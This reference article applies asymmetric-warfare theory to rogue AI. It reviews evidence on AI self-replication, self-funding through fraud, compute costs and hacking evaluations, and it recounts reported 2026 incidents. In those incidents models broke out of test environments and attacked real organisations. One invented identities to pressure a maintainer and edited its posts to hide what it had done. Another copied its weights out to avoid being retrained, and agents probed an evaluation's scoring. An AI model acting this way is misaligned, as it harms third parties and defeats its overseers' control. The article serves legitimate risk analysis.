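# Whether AI systems could wage asymmetric conflict against states and populations, and how they differ from human adversaries

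## What is an asymmetric strategy, and when does the weaker side win?

Asymmetric conflict is a fight between sides of very unequal strength, such as a colonial power and a nationalist movement, or a government and a terrorist cell. The weaker side usually loses if it fights the way the stronger side does, so it looks for an asymmetric strategy, one that avoids the opponent's strengths and instead exploits its weak points, increases its losses or wears down its will to continue.

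Scholars developed the theory of asymmetric strategies by studying human fighters. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety now argue that a rogue AI could use the same strategies against people. A rogue AI is an AI system, or a group of copies of one, that acts outside the control of any person or organisation. It need not be conscious or malicious. It would start with no army, territory or legal standing, against states that have all three, so the record of how weak sides have fought, and how often they have won, is a reasonable place to begin.

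The main forms of asymmetric strategy differ in what the weaker side attacks and what it hopes to gain. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) defines guerrilla war as organising part of a society to inflict losses on an opponent, using armed forces trained to avoid direct confrontation. In the Murid War of 1830–59, for instance, Muslim tribes of the Caucasus struck Russian columns and disappeared into the forests of Chechnya before the Russians could hit back.

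Terrorism hurts or frightens civilians, usually to put pressure on a government. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the attack to show what a small group with limited expertise can do. Sabotage damages equipment that the opponent relies on, often in secret. Stronger sides use it too. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts the computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, among operations that only states or highly skilled operatives could manage.

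Subversion works from inside an institution or alliance. *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency* (Metz, 2024) describes how Maoist insurgencies often began as "united fronts" with other groups, and how the Communist Party eventually took full control of them. Blackmail is a demand backed by a threat that the attacker will drop if the victim complies. In 2021, criminals locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which paid a ransom of several million dollars to get its data back. Real campaigns mix these forms. An insurgency may ambush soldiers, bomb a restaurant and extort money in the same month.

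### Unequal stakes

*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) starts from the observation that colonial armies crushed most resistance quickly before the Second World War but not after it. France, for example, held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only 15,000 men, but lost in 1954 despite having nearly 200,000 troops there.

Mack pointed out that the insurgents could not invade France or the United States, a fact he thought people had ignored because it was so obvious. French and American troops were already in the insurgents' country, so the war was total for the insurgents and limited for the other side. Occupation united rival local groups and made them willing to bear enormous losses. For the occupying government, the war had to compete with every other public purpose for money and conscripts, and citizens who were in no danger began to ask what the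 sacrifices were for. At the peak of the ground war in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up less than a quarter of one per cent of the American population. The United States had many more people it could have sent, but politics prevented it from doing so.

From this Mack concludes that the weaker side must keep a minimum degree of invulnerability to avoid defeat, by hiding among a friendly population, in a city, or in mountains and forests. To win, it must also steadily inflict losses on the stronger side. Dead soldiers and wrecked equipment matter only when they lead to political disputes, such as quarrels over taxes, the draft or the morality of the war. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's summary from 1969: "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose."

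Algeria is Mack's clearest case. French troops under General Massu destroyed the rebels' network in the Battle of Algiers, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. France still gave up within four years, and President de Gaulle granted all the rebels' original demands. The French army's use of torture had provoked opposition at home, though Mack thinks the war's burden on the French themselves mattered more.

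This mechanism works only against an opponent that could survive losing. When both sides believe their survival is at stake, Mack expects divisions at home to shrink, and a state might well see a rogue AI as a threat to its survival.

### Matching strategies

Arreguín-Toft thinks Mack's account is incomplete. Strong states often behave as if their survival were at stake when it isn't. Britain, for example, fought two tiny Boer republics because it had convinced itself that its empire's safety depended on the Cape sea route to India. Unequal stakes also don't explain why some asymmetric wars end quickly and others drag on, or why weak sides win more often now than they did in the nineteenth century.

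He looks instead at how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct approach targets the opponent's armed forces, to destroy its capacity to fight. An indirect approach targets its will to fight, as guerrilla war does, and as a strong side does when it bombs cities or terrorises villagers. The stronger side should win quickly if both sides use the same approach, because nothing deflects its advantage. If they use opposite approaches, the war should drag on and the weaker side should win. A strong side that expected an easy victory then has to escalate or look incompetent, and pressure to quit builds at home. The theory therefore includes Mack's mechanism as a consequence of a war going on too long.

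To test this, Arreguín-Toft examined the wars of 1800–1998 in the Correlates of War data set, a standard catalogue of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. For each side he multiplied population by the size of the armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because strong states have commitments elsewhere, and counted the war as asymmetric if the ratio was still at least five to one. For the United States alone against North Vietnam, the ratio was about 49 to one. The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of the asymmetric wars.

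Those odds change a lot depending on whether both sides use the same strategic approach. Strong sides won 76 per cent of wars in which they did, but only 37 per cent of wars in which the approaches were opposite, with the weaker side winning the other 63 per cent. Opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years compared with 2.69 for same-approach wars.

Arreguín-Toft's later book, also titled *How the Weak Win Wars*, covers a slightly different set of 200 wars up to 2003, of which strong sides won 71.5 per cent.

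| Period | Wars won by the strong side (Arreguín-Toft's book) | Wars fought by opposite approaches (Arreguín-Toft's article) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–99 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–49 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–99 (article: to 1998) | 48.8% | 22.2% |

Most of the weaker side's wins in the data are exceptions to the theory, so the common reading of these figures, that the right strategy beats power, is too strong. Multiplying the right-hand column by the number of wars in each period gives only about 22 opposite-approach wars out of 170. The weaker side won roughly 14 of those and about a quarter of the other 148, or some 35. The theory also explains little of the trend. At the win rates above, a rise in opposite-approach wars from 6 to 22 per cent should have raised the weaker side's share of victories by about six percentage points, but that share rose by almost forty.

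The results also depend on how Arreguín-Toft coded the wars. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, and he reduced wars with several phases to one strategy for each side. He acknowledges that the data could show only a correlation, and that many civil and colonial wars left no record of the forces or strategies involved.

The data also leave out movements that are defeated early, such as one the police break up in its first month, because they never reach 1,000 battle deaths a year. Metz points out that most insurgencies never take root, grow strong or reach their goals, and that the famous successes of the Cold War misled some experts into thinking skilful insurgents were unstoppable. Thirty per cent is probably a generous estimate of a new movement's chance of winning. A newly escaped AI would look more like a new movement than like the Vietminh, the Vietnamese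 nationalists who beat France in 1954.

Guerrillas also depend on some restraint from the enemy, because they leave their farms and families within its reach. In the Murid War, the Russians eventually felled the forests of Chechnya and shelled the mountain strongholds to rubble with heavy artillery, and resistance soon collapsed. Arreguín-Toft finds that what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, can defeat guerrillas because it destroys their hiding places and the people who support them.

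### From Mao's phases to six requirements

The best-known account of how a weak side gets from survival to victory comes from the Chinese Communist leader Mao Zedong. In 1938, during the Japanese invasion, he expected the war to pass through three stages (*Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*). In the first, the enemy attacks and the weaker side gives ground while guerrillas set up base areas behind the enemy's lines. The second is a stalemate, in which the invader runs short of troops and stops to hold what it has taken, guerrilla fighting becomes the main form of war, and the weaker side prepares for an offensive. In the third, the weaker side attacks and the enemy retreats. Insurgents from Algeria to Cuba later took Mao's war as their model.

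Mao thought that a war becomes protracted only if the weaker side has advantages that grow with time. He noted that big countries often annex small ones without a long war. China had its size, growing unity and foreign support, and it also kept a large regular army throughout the war, which most insurgents lack.

Metz considers the model obsolete. He thinks it worked only in farming societies where land was very unequally held and the government could not or would not govern the remote countryside. He also notes that conventional battlefield victories ended the Chinese and Vietnamese wars. Movements that never got beyond guerrilla attacks and terrorism succeeded only against deeply flawed regimes, such as Batista's in Cuba. So hiding and harassing keep a movement alive, but it still needs some way for the war to end in its favour.

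Taken together, these authors suggest six things that a weaker side needs for a successful campaign:

1. A refuge. Arreguín-Toft holds that guerrilla war requires sanctuary, whether physical (swamps, mountains, jungle) or political (a weakly defended border, a sympathetic neighbour).
2. Supplies. Metz lists foreign sponsors, donations, extortion, theft, smuggling and drugs as sources of money, while weapons come from sponsors, captured stocks, workshops or the open market.
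3. A means of doing harm. Costs have to accumulate for Mack's mechanism to work, so the weaker side must be able to strike again and again.
4. People or machines to act in the physical world. Guerrillas draw intelligence, transport and replacements from a supportive population.
5. Endurance with cohesion. The movement has to outlast its opponent and remain one movement while doing so. Metz notes a trade-off: networks of small cells are harder to eradicate, but they struggle to gather enough power to win.
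6. An outcome that the opponent can accept. France could leave Algeria and still be France. Arreguín-Toft also counts eight asymmetric wars in which amnesties, power sharing, reforms or other conciliation affected the result.

The list is this reference's own synthesis, and none of these authors sets it out in this form. It describes what a campaign needs. A single atrocity needs less, so an AI that failed half of these tests might still kill a great many people. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had a poison and a few people willing to carry it. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), the group wanted to bring about the end of the world, which no government could have conceded.

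### The claim about rogue AI

Training an AI model produces its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Each running instance is a copy, and many copies can run at once from the same weights. Running them takes compute, meaning processors and the electricity to power them. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps, whereas an ordinary chatbot just answers questions. The comparison with guerrillas is already a little inexact, because shutting down one copy leaves the weights intact, yet no copy can do anything without compute.

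Hendrycks and colleagues in 2023 defined rogue AIs as "systems that pursue goals against our interests". This is narrower than the definition above, which requires only that nobody is in control. In their account, rogue AIs could steal money and cryptocurrency through cyberattacks, as North Korea does, and copy their own weights onto poorly monitored data centres, where they would be hard to eradicate. The AIs could hire humans to do physical work and provide armed protection for their hardware. They could demonstrate a biological weapon and threaten mutual destruction if humanity moved against them. They could also ally with states or factions and play them off against one another, offering weapons technology in return for protection.

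The 2025 version explicitly compares AI with human adversaries: "An unleashed AI could draw on the methods of rogue states." Hendrycks and colleagues again use North Korea as the model. They suggest that a sufficiently advanced system might copy and improve on the country's thefts, spread copies of itself across scattered data centres, use the stolen money to fund larger projects, and break into cameras and private messages to blackmail or manipulate its opponents. They warn that people may not be able to regain control if even one powerful system gets loose.

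Both passages are conjecture, extrapolating from what states and criminals have done to what a capable AI might do, with no experiment in support. Of the six requirements, both cover refuge, supplies and means of harm fairly directly, and the 2023 passage adds hired help. Neither explains how a large number of copies would stay committed to one purpose for years under pressure. The threat of mutual destruction, which would presumably make humanity leave the AI alone, is the closest either comes to an outcome both sides could accept.

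Both works also describe routes to disaster that involve no asymmetric campaign, so the history of guerrilla warfare is little help in understanding them. People might gradually hand over control to AI systems until they could no longer take it back. Or an AI might take over household and factory robots and use them to spread biological weapons, ending the conflict in a single attack.

It also matters whether a person controls the AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats terrorists who use AI separately from AI that has escaped human control, and reserves the phrase "rogue actors" for terrorist groups and small pariah states. The distinction is less clear when someone releases an agent on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that in 2023, a month after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, an open-source project turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT and instructed it to "destroy humanity".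 It compiled research on nuclear weapons, sent some tweets and got no further. Such an agent is a tool as long as the person who started it can stop it, and a rogue AI once nobody can, whatever its instructions and whoever wrote them. A criminal's break-in with AI help is therefore good evidence of what the software can do, but much weaker evidence that a system could pick its own targets, pay for its own computers and keep operating without human support.

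## Could an AI survive and supply itself outside human control?

Refuge and supplies come first among the six things a weaker side needs, and for a rogue AI they are almost the same thing. A guerrilla can hide in a forest and eat food that villagers bring, but a rogue AI can't do anything without compute, so it has to hide on a running computer. It must either pay for that computer or use it without the owner noticing.

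The best-known account of how an AI might sustain itself outside human control is *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The paper describes how AI agents might escape, earn money, obtain compute, multiply and withstand attempts to shut them down. METR looked for obstacles at each stage that would stop them.

### From one loose model to a population

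A model could escape its developer's control in several ways. Thieves could steal the weights, or the developer could publish them and a user could start an agent that nobody can recall. The model might also copy its own weights out of the developer's systems. There is some evidence that models will try this, though only under special conditions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus, a model made by Anthropic, on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in a control condition.

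There is less evidence outside such set-ups. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate. In 2026 another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, but did not take its weights with it. A model might not need to leave its developer's systems to escape human control. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge.

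AI agents outside human control would need an income. METR's example was business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to get a company to send them money. METR estimated that AI agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of that market. The 5 per cent is an assumption, useful mainly for showing how much money the fraud brings in. Existing gangs would compete for the same victims, and banks and companies would presumably tighten their checks as losses rose.

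The agents then have to buy processors. An AI is not a legal person and cannot sign a contract in its own name, but METR did not expect sellers' basic identity checks to stop a capable system. METR also pointed to the consumer market, estimating that gaming graphics cards made up about a tenth of the computing power then used to run AI models.

From there the agents would spend their surplus on more processors and run more copies. They would spread across many sites, so that the rest would keep running if police closed one. METR consulted specialists and concluded that competent agents could probably keep most of these sites hidden.

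METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale AI replication, but an attempt could still fail because it would have to get through several difficult stages. METR based its conclusion on estimates and interviews, and did not have a model attempt the whole sequence.

### What a thousand copies would cost

The money stage is easy to check roughly because cloud companies rent out processors by the hour. Air and colleagues used Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. One of the larger ones they used has 122 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and takes up about 119 gigabytes. It runs on two H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre processors. According to Air and colleagues, a pair rents for $5 to $8 an hour. A smaller Qwen model with 27 billion parameters needs only one A100, an older Nvidia processor,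 at $1 to $2 an hour.

The strongest commercial models are probably much bigger, but their developers generally do not publish their sizes. A hypothetical model with ten trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would have ten terabytes of weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard machine with eight of them has 640 gigabytes, and sixteen machines would only just hold the weights. Twenty machines, or 160 processors, would leave some working memory. The table applies the same rental price to this model.

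| Model | Processors per copy | Cost of one copy per day | Cost of 1,000 copies per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters | 1 A100 | $24–48 | $9–18 million |
| Qwen, 122 billion parameters | 2 H100s | $120–192 | $44–70 million |
| Imaginary model, 10 trillion parameters | 160 H100s | $9,600–15,360 | $3.5–5.6 billion |

A thousand copies of the 122-billion-parameter model would therefore need to bring in between $120,000 and $192,000 a day to pay the rent alone. If the agents made $200 million a year from fraud, they could pay the rent for about three or four times that many copies. The same money would keep only about 36 to 57 copies of the hypothetical model running.

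These calculations assume that each copy has its own hardware. But one installation can run many copies at once, which greatly lowers the cost per copy, and a few installations might be enough for a thousand copies of even a very large model. However, sharing makes the copies easier to shut down, because unplugging an installation stops every copy running on it.

Copying a file costs almost nothing, so the largest population that AI agents could support is roughly their total income divided by the rent for the computers that run one copy. Doubling the number of copies would not double the number of companies that fall for fraudulent emails, so past some point new copies would mostly take victims from old ones. The population would then stop growing unless the agents found another source of money or stopped paying for their computers.

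An agent could avoid the hardware problem by buying access to someone else's model from an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and charges for their use. The agent would then depend on the provider, which could cut it off. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, consider traffic to these providers the most reliable place to look for a rogue agent.

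### Tests of the separate skills

Researchers have mostly tested the stages one at a time, which is safer than letting a model try the whole sequence on the open internet. The main set of tests is RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025 and the UK AI Security Institute uses in its evaluations. It covers four areas: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights, setting up a copy on new hardware and keeping it running. The tasks include passing financial services' customer checks and buying compute from a cloud provider.

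The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. This generous scoring method suits tasks that an agent can safely repeat, such as fixing its own faulty program, better than tasks where a single failure might alert a bank.

The UK AI Security Institute later tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The top models did best at simplified versions of the early steps of obtaining money and compute. They struggled more with installing a copy of themselves on a machine and keeping access to it. The Institute still thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps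 in sequence without anyone noticing.

An AI would have to complete every step to live on its own, so a score of 60 per cent on separate tasks can overstate how close it is. With a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages, and one try at each, it would get through all of them only about 13 per cent of the time. Real attempts would not follow this calculation exactly, since an agent can sometimes try again and a model that is good at one stage is probably good at the next.

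Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, tested eight models on a narrower benchmark of five tasks, ranging from copying a program within one folder to placing a copy on a neighbouring virtual machine. Some tasks also required the copy to keep running, or to restart later, after the original had finished. The models passed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations, or 65 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight model GLM-4.5 passed all five tasks, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5 passed two.

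SOCK grades replication and persistence separately on scales from 0 to 5, and the models reached level 2 on both. None of the five tasks went above level 2, so the models may be capable of more. However, they had to copy only the agent's program, not the model's weights. The test machines had about one gigabyte of disk space, less than a hundredth of what the larger Qwen model needs. Raizada and colleagues consider earning money and buying compute central to the more advanced levels, but left them out because they are hard to simulate. SOCK therefore tests a skill that would be useful to a rogue AI, but provides little evidence about whether it could survive.

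Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies covering models up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they included on the subject conflicted. They read one, RepliBench, as showing that models fell short of what replication requires. In the other, an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2025), an agent running a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself in 70 per cent of trials.

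The two results are easier to reconcile than the "speculative" rating suggests. Pan and colleagues gave the agent direct access to the machine it was to copy itself to, while Black and colleagues also tested whether models could obtain money and computers. In 2025, models could apparently copy themselves fairly easily but could not easily obtain a machine to copy themselves to. The rating grades the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues stress that it is not an estimate of probability. They add that highly realistic evidence may be impossible to collect responsibly for the most dangerous abilities. Here, a convincing experiment would involve releasing a model to see whether anyone could recover it.

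### Copying from one machine to the next

Models from 2026 are much better at taking over a machine, at least a badly protected one. Air and colleagues, whose work on this comes mostly from the research group Palisade, told agents to break into a server and install a working copy of a model on it. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse the task, compared with 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4 over about seven months. The researchers had all these models install the larger Qwen model rather than copy themselves, because their own weights sit on company servers that the agents could not reach.

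The Qwen models did copy their own weights. The 27-billion-parameter version succeeded in 33 per cent of runs and the 122-billion-parameter version in 19 per cent, again leaving out refusals. In a further trial, the researchers started the smaller model on a computer in Canada with a single instruction. It broke into a machine in the United States and set up a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped it.

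This is the strongest evidence so far that an AI could spread without renting servers. The researchers acknowledge that they made the task easier in several ways. Each server had one simple flaw and no active defences, and the login details were stored where a successful intruder would find them. The agents also knew which machine to attack. Outside the experiment, a copy would first have to find a server that it could break into and that had enough processing power to run it. Few computers on the internet have suitable processors, and Air and colleagues think finding such a server would probably be the main bottleneck.

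The success rate also fell along the chain, from 19 per cent for the first machine to 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third in a separate series of runs with the 122-billion-parameter model. The headline rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. At the third stage it refused in 327 of 421 runs, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to just over 1 per cent. Refusals are poor protection, however, because anyone who has the weights can train them away.

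A population of AI copies grows only if each copy sets up more than one successor, on average, before someone shuts it down. At a 6 per cent success rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts for every success. The number of attempts it could make would depend on how many vulnerable machines it could find and how long it stayed undisturbed. The experiment measured neither, and no owner was trying to get the server back. An AI could survive on a hijacked computer only if it kept its access, and keeping access was among the weaker skills in the RepliBench results.

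An open-weight model's weights are publicly available, so it doesn't need to break into another computer to keep a copy of them. In some successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, instead of transferring them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. If every running copy of such a model were destroyed, the file would still be available, but a person would have to start the model again.

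Bollinger and colleagues judged in June 2026 that AI systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities needed to escape and acquire resources without human help, though they thought the gap was closing rapidly. The experiments support this judgment. They provide considerable evidence about AI systems copying themselves and some about their breaking into other computers, but no AI in them earned the money to pay for its own operation.

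### Why a rogue population might stay small

METR decided to give rogue replication lower priority than other threats, though its researchers disagreed about how much it mattered. Anthropic and OpenAI have also lowered its priority. Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer delays releases. These decisions are weak evidence that the danger is small, since measured performance was rising over the same period and other abilities may simply have looked more urgent.

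The size of the best models is a stronger objection. The AI systems most capable of fighting a state are also the hardest to house, because they need many high-end processors with fast connections between them, and a site like that is harder to hide than a single rented server. In the 2026 experiments, the model that was best at hacking was not the one that was copied. A frontier model that could not copy its own weights to a new site might install a smaller model there instead, or train one to imitate it, but the surviving copies would be less capable than the original. This objection is weakening because smaller models are improving quickly. In these tests, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the larger one and needed only one processor.

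Rogue copies would also have to compete with AI systems that people still control. The leading companies have far more processors than a fraud ring could rent, and they use them to train better models, some of which will guard the banks and servers that the rogue copies depend on. A rogue population that could not improve itself at the same pace would find its victims harder to rob each year. This is a strong reason to doubt that escaped agents could rival a state just by multiplying. The reason is weaker if the companies slow down, for instance because governments decide that new models are too dangerous to train, since a rogue population would not observe the pause. Governments that could enforce a pause could presumably also restrict the sale of processors, though finding the many already in private hands would be harder than supervising a few large companies.

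None of this shows that authorities could completely remove a small population of AI copies. Limiting its size would be easier, because each additional copy needs more hardware and income and leaves more for investigators to find. Metz's trade-off between being hard to eradicate and being strong enough to win seems to apply here almost unchanged. On the 2026 evidence, a few hundred copies of a mid-sized model, funded by fraud and running on scattered machines, look feasible or close to it. They would have the minimum invulnerability that Mack thought a weaker side needs to avoid defeat, as long as they could keep paying for servers or finding badly defended ones. Running many copies of frontier models would require billions of dollars a year or control of very conspicuous data centers.

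## Could an AI sabotage networks and infrastructure?

A rogue AI that had found somewhere to run would still need a way to hurt its opponent, which is the third of the six requirements. Breaking into computers is the obvious place to start, because the AI can do it remotely, without a body or human helpers. Researchers have also measured hacking ability directly.

### Tests on simulated networks

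The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must break into on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines, according to The Decoder. A full attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack.

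AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. Nobody was defending The Last Ones, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs a power station or factory. It got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the machinery. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that by May the model had solved that range too.

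| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
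| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is AISI's attempt at a well-protected network. It has three separate sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches individual machines for malicious activity. The designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that they spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models tested their own hypotheses about the network and built or repaired tools as they went.

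The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off some of Windows' protections, and no security team was watching. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI acknowledging that a set-up error let the models start further inside the network than it had intended. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

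Tests against real software had similar results. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest level on its scale of cyber danger, partly because the model combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, found that the model discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used programs. But it failed most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest ones.

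A rogue AI might not have a model this good. Open-weight models are the easiest to house, and AISI found in 2026 that, on separate hacking tasks, the best of them matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. They were further behind on the ranges. If the lag holds, though, a rogue AI would get today's best hacking skills within about a year.

AISI also measured whether a model would attack targets nobody had told it to attack. In September it put GPT-6 Astra in a simulation where the model could reach imitation internet sites outside the scope of its task. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack reaches victims through software they get from someone else. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes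 Astra inventing identities to deceive software developers and using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

Astra often asked permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed it was in a simulation. Several real incidents that summer make it harder to attribute the behaviour to the simulation alone.

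### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident began in July, in an OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills. Agents got out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, and between 11 and 13 July they attacked the model library Hugging Face. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation but were exchanging messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than steal the answers.

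Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. Hugging Face's staff had trouble getting American models to help analyse the attack because safeguards meant to stop attackers slowed them down. The attacking agents were under no such restriction. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that the staff used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead.

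OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that the company's models had broken into three organisations' real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. In all four, the model was told in a contractor's exercise that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The models were looking for a "flag", a piece of secret information planted in a fictional target.

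Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software, which required an email address. It tried to buy a phone number to register an email account, using payment credentials and looking for cryptocurrency, but failed. It then found a free email provider that didn't require a phone number and that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to access a security company's database. The episode is a small test of the supply problem for a rogue AI, which the model got around by finding a free service when it couldn't pay.

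Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped after identifying them as real. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties after it was unable to abandon its task. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted its cyber evaluations that day and told the victims on 27 July. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the first three victims had not noticed the breaches.

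Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise, but it has since partly withdrawn that explanation. It replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points, editing the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. One of the monitors that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it was misled by the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

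In the same weeks, AISI had an incident of its own while running a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with live internet access and with the developers' safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project to solve the challenge. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

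The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They shut down every run within an hour of the alert, three days after the behaviour began. Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence and no coordination between agents in its own four incidents. Its assessment did not include the AISI runs, in which Mythos 5 hid evidence of its actions and left instructions that later agents found and used.

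In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Help Net Security reported that the agent opened public and non-public files. Access to the statistics portal does not show that the agent could have interrupted payments to patients.

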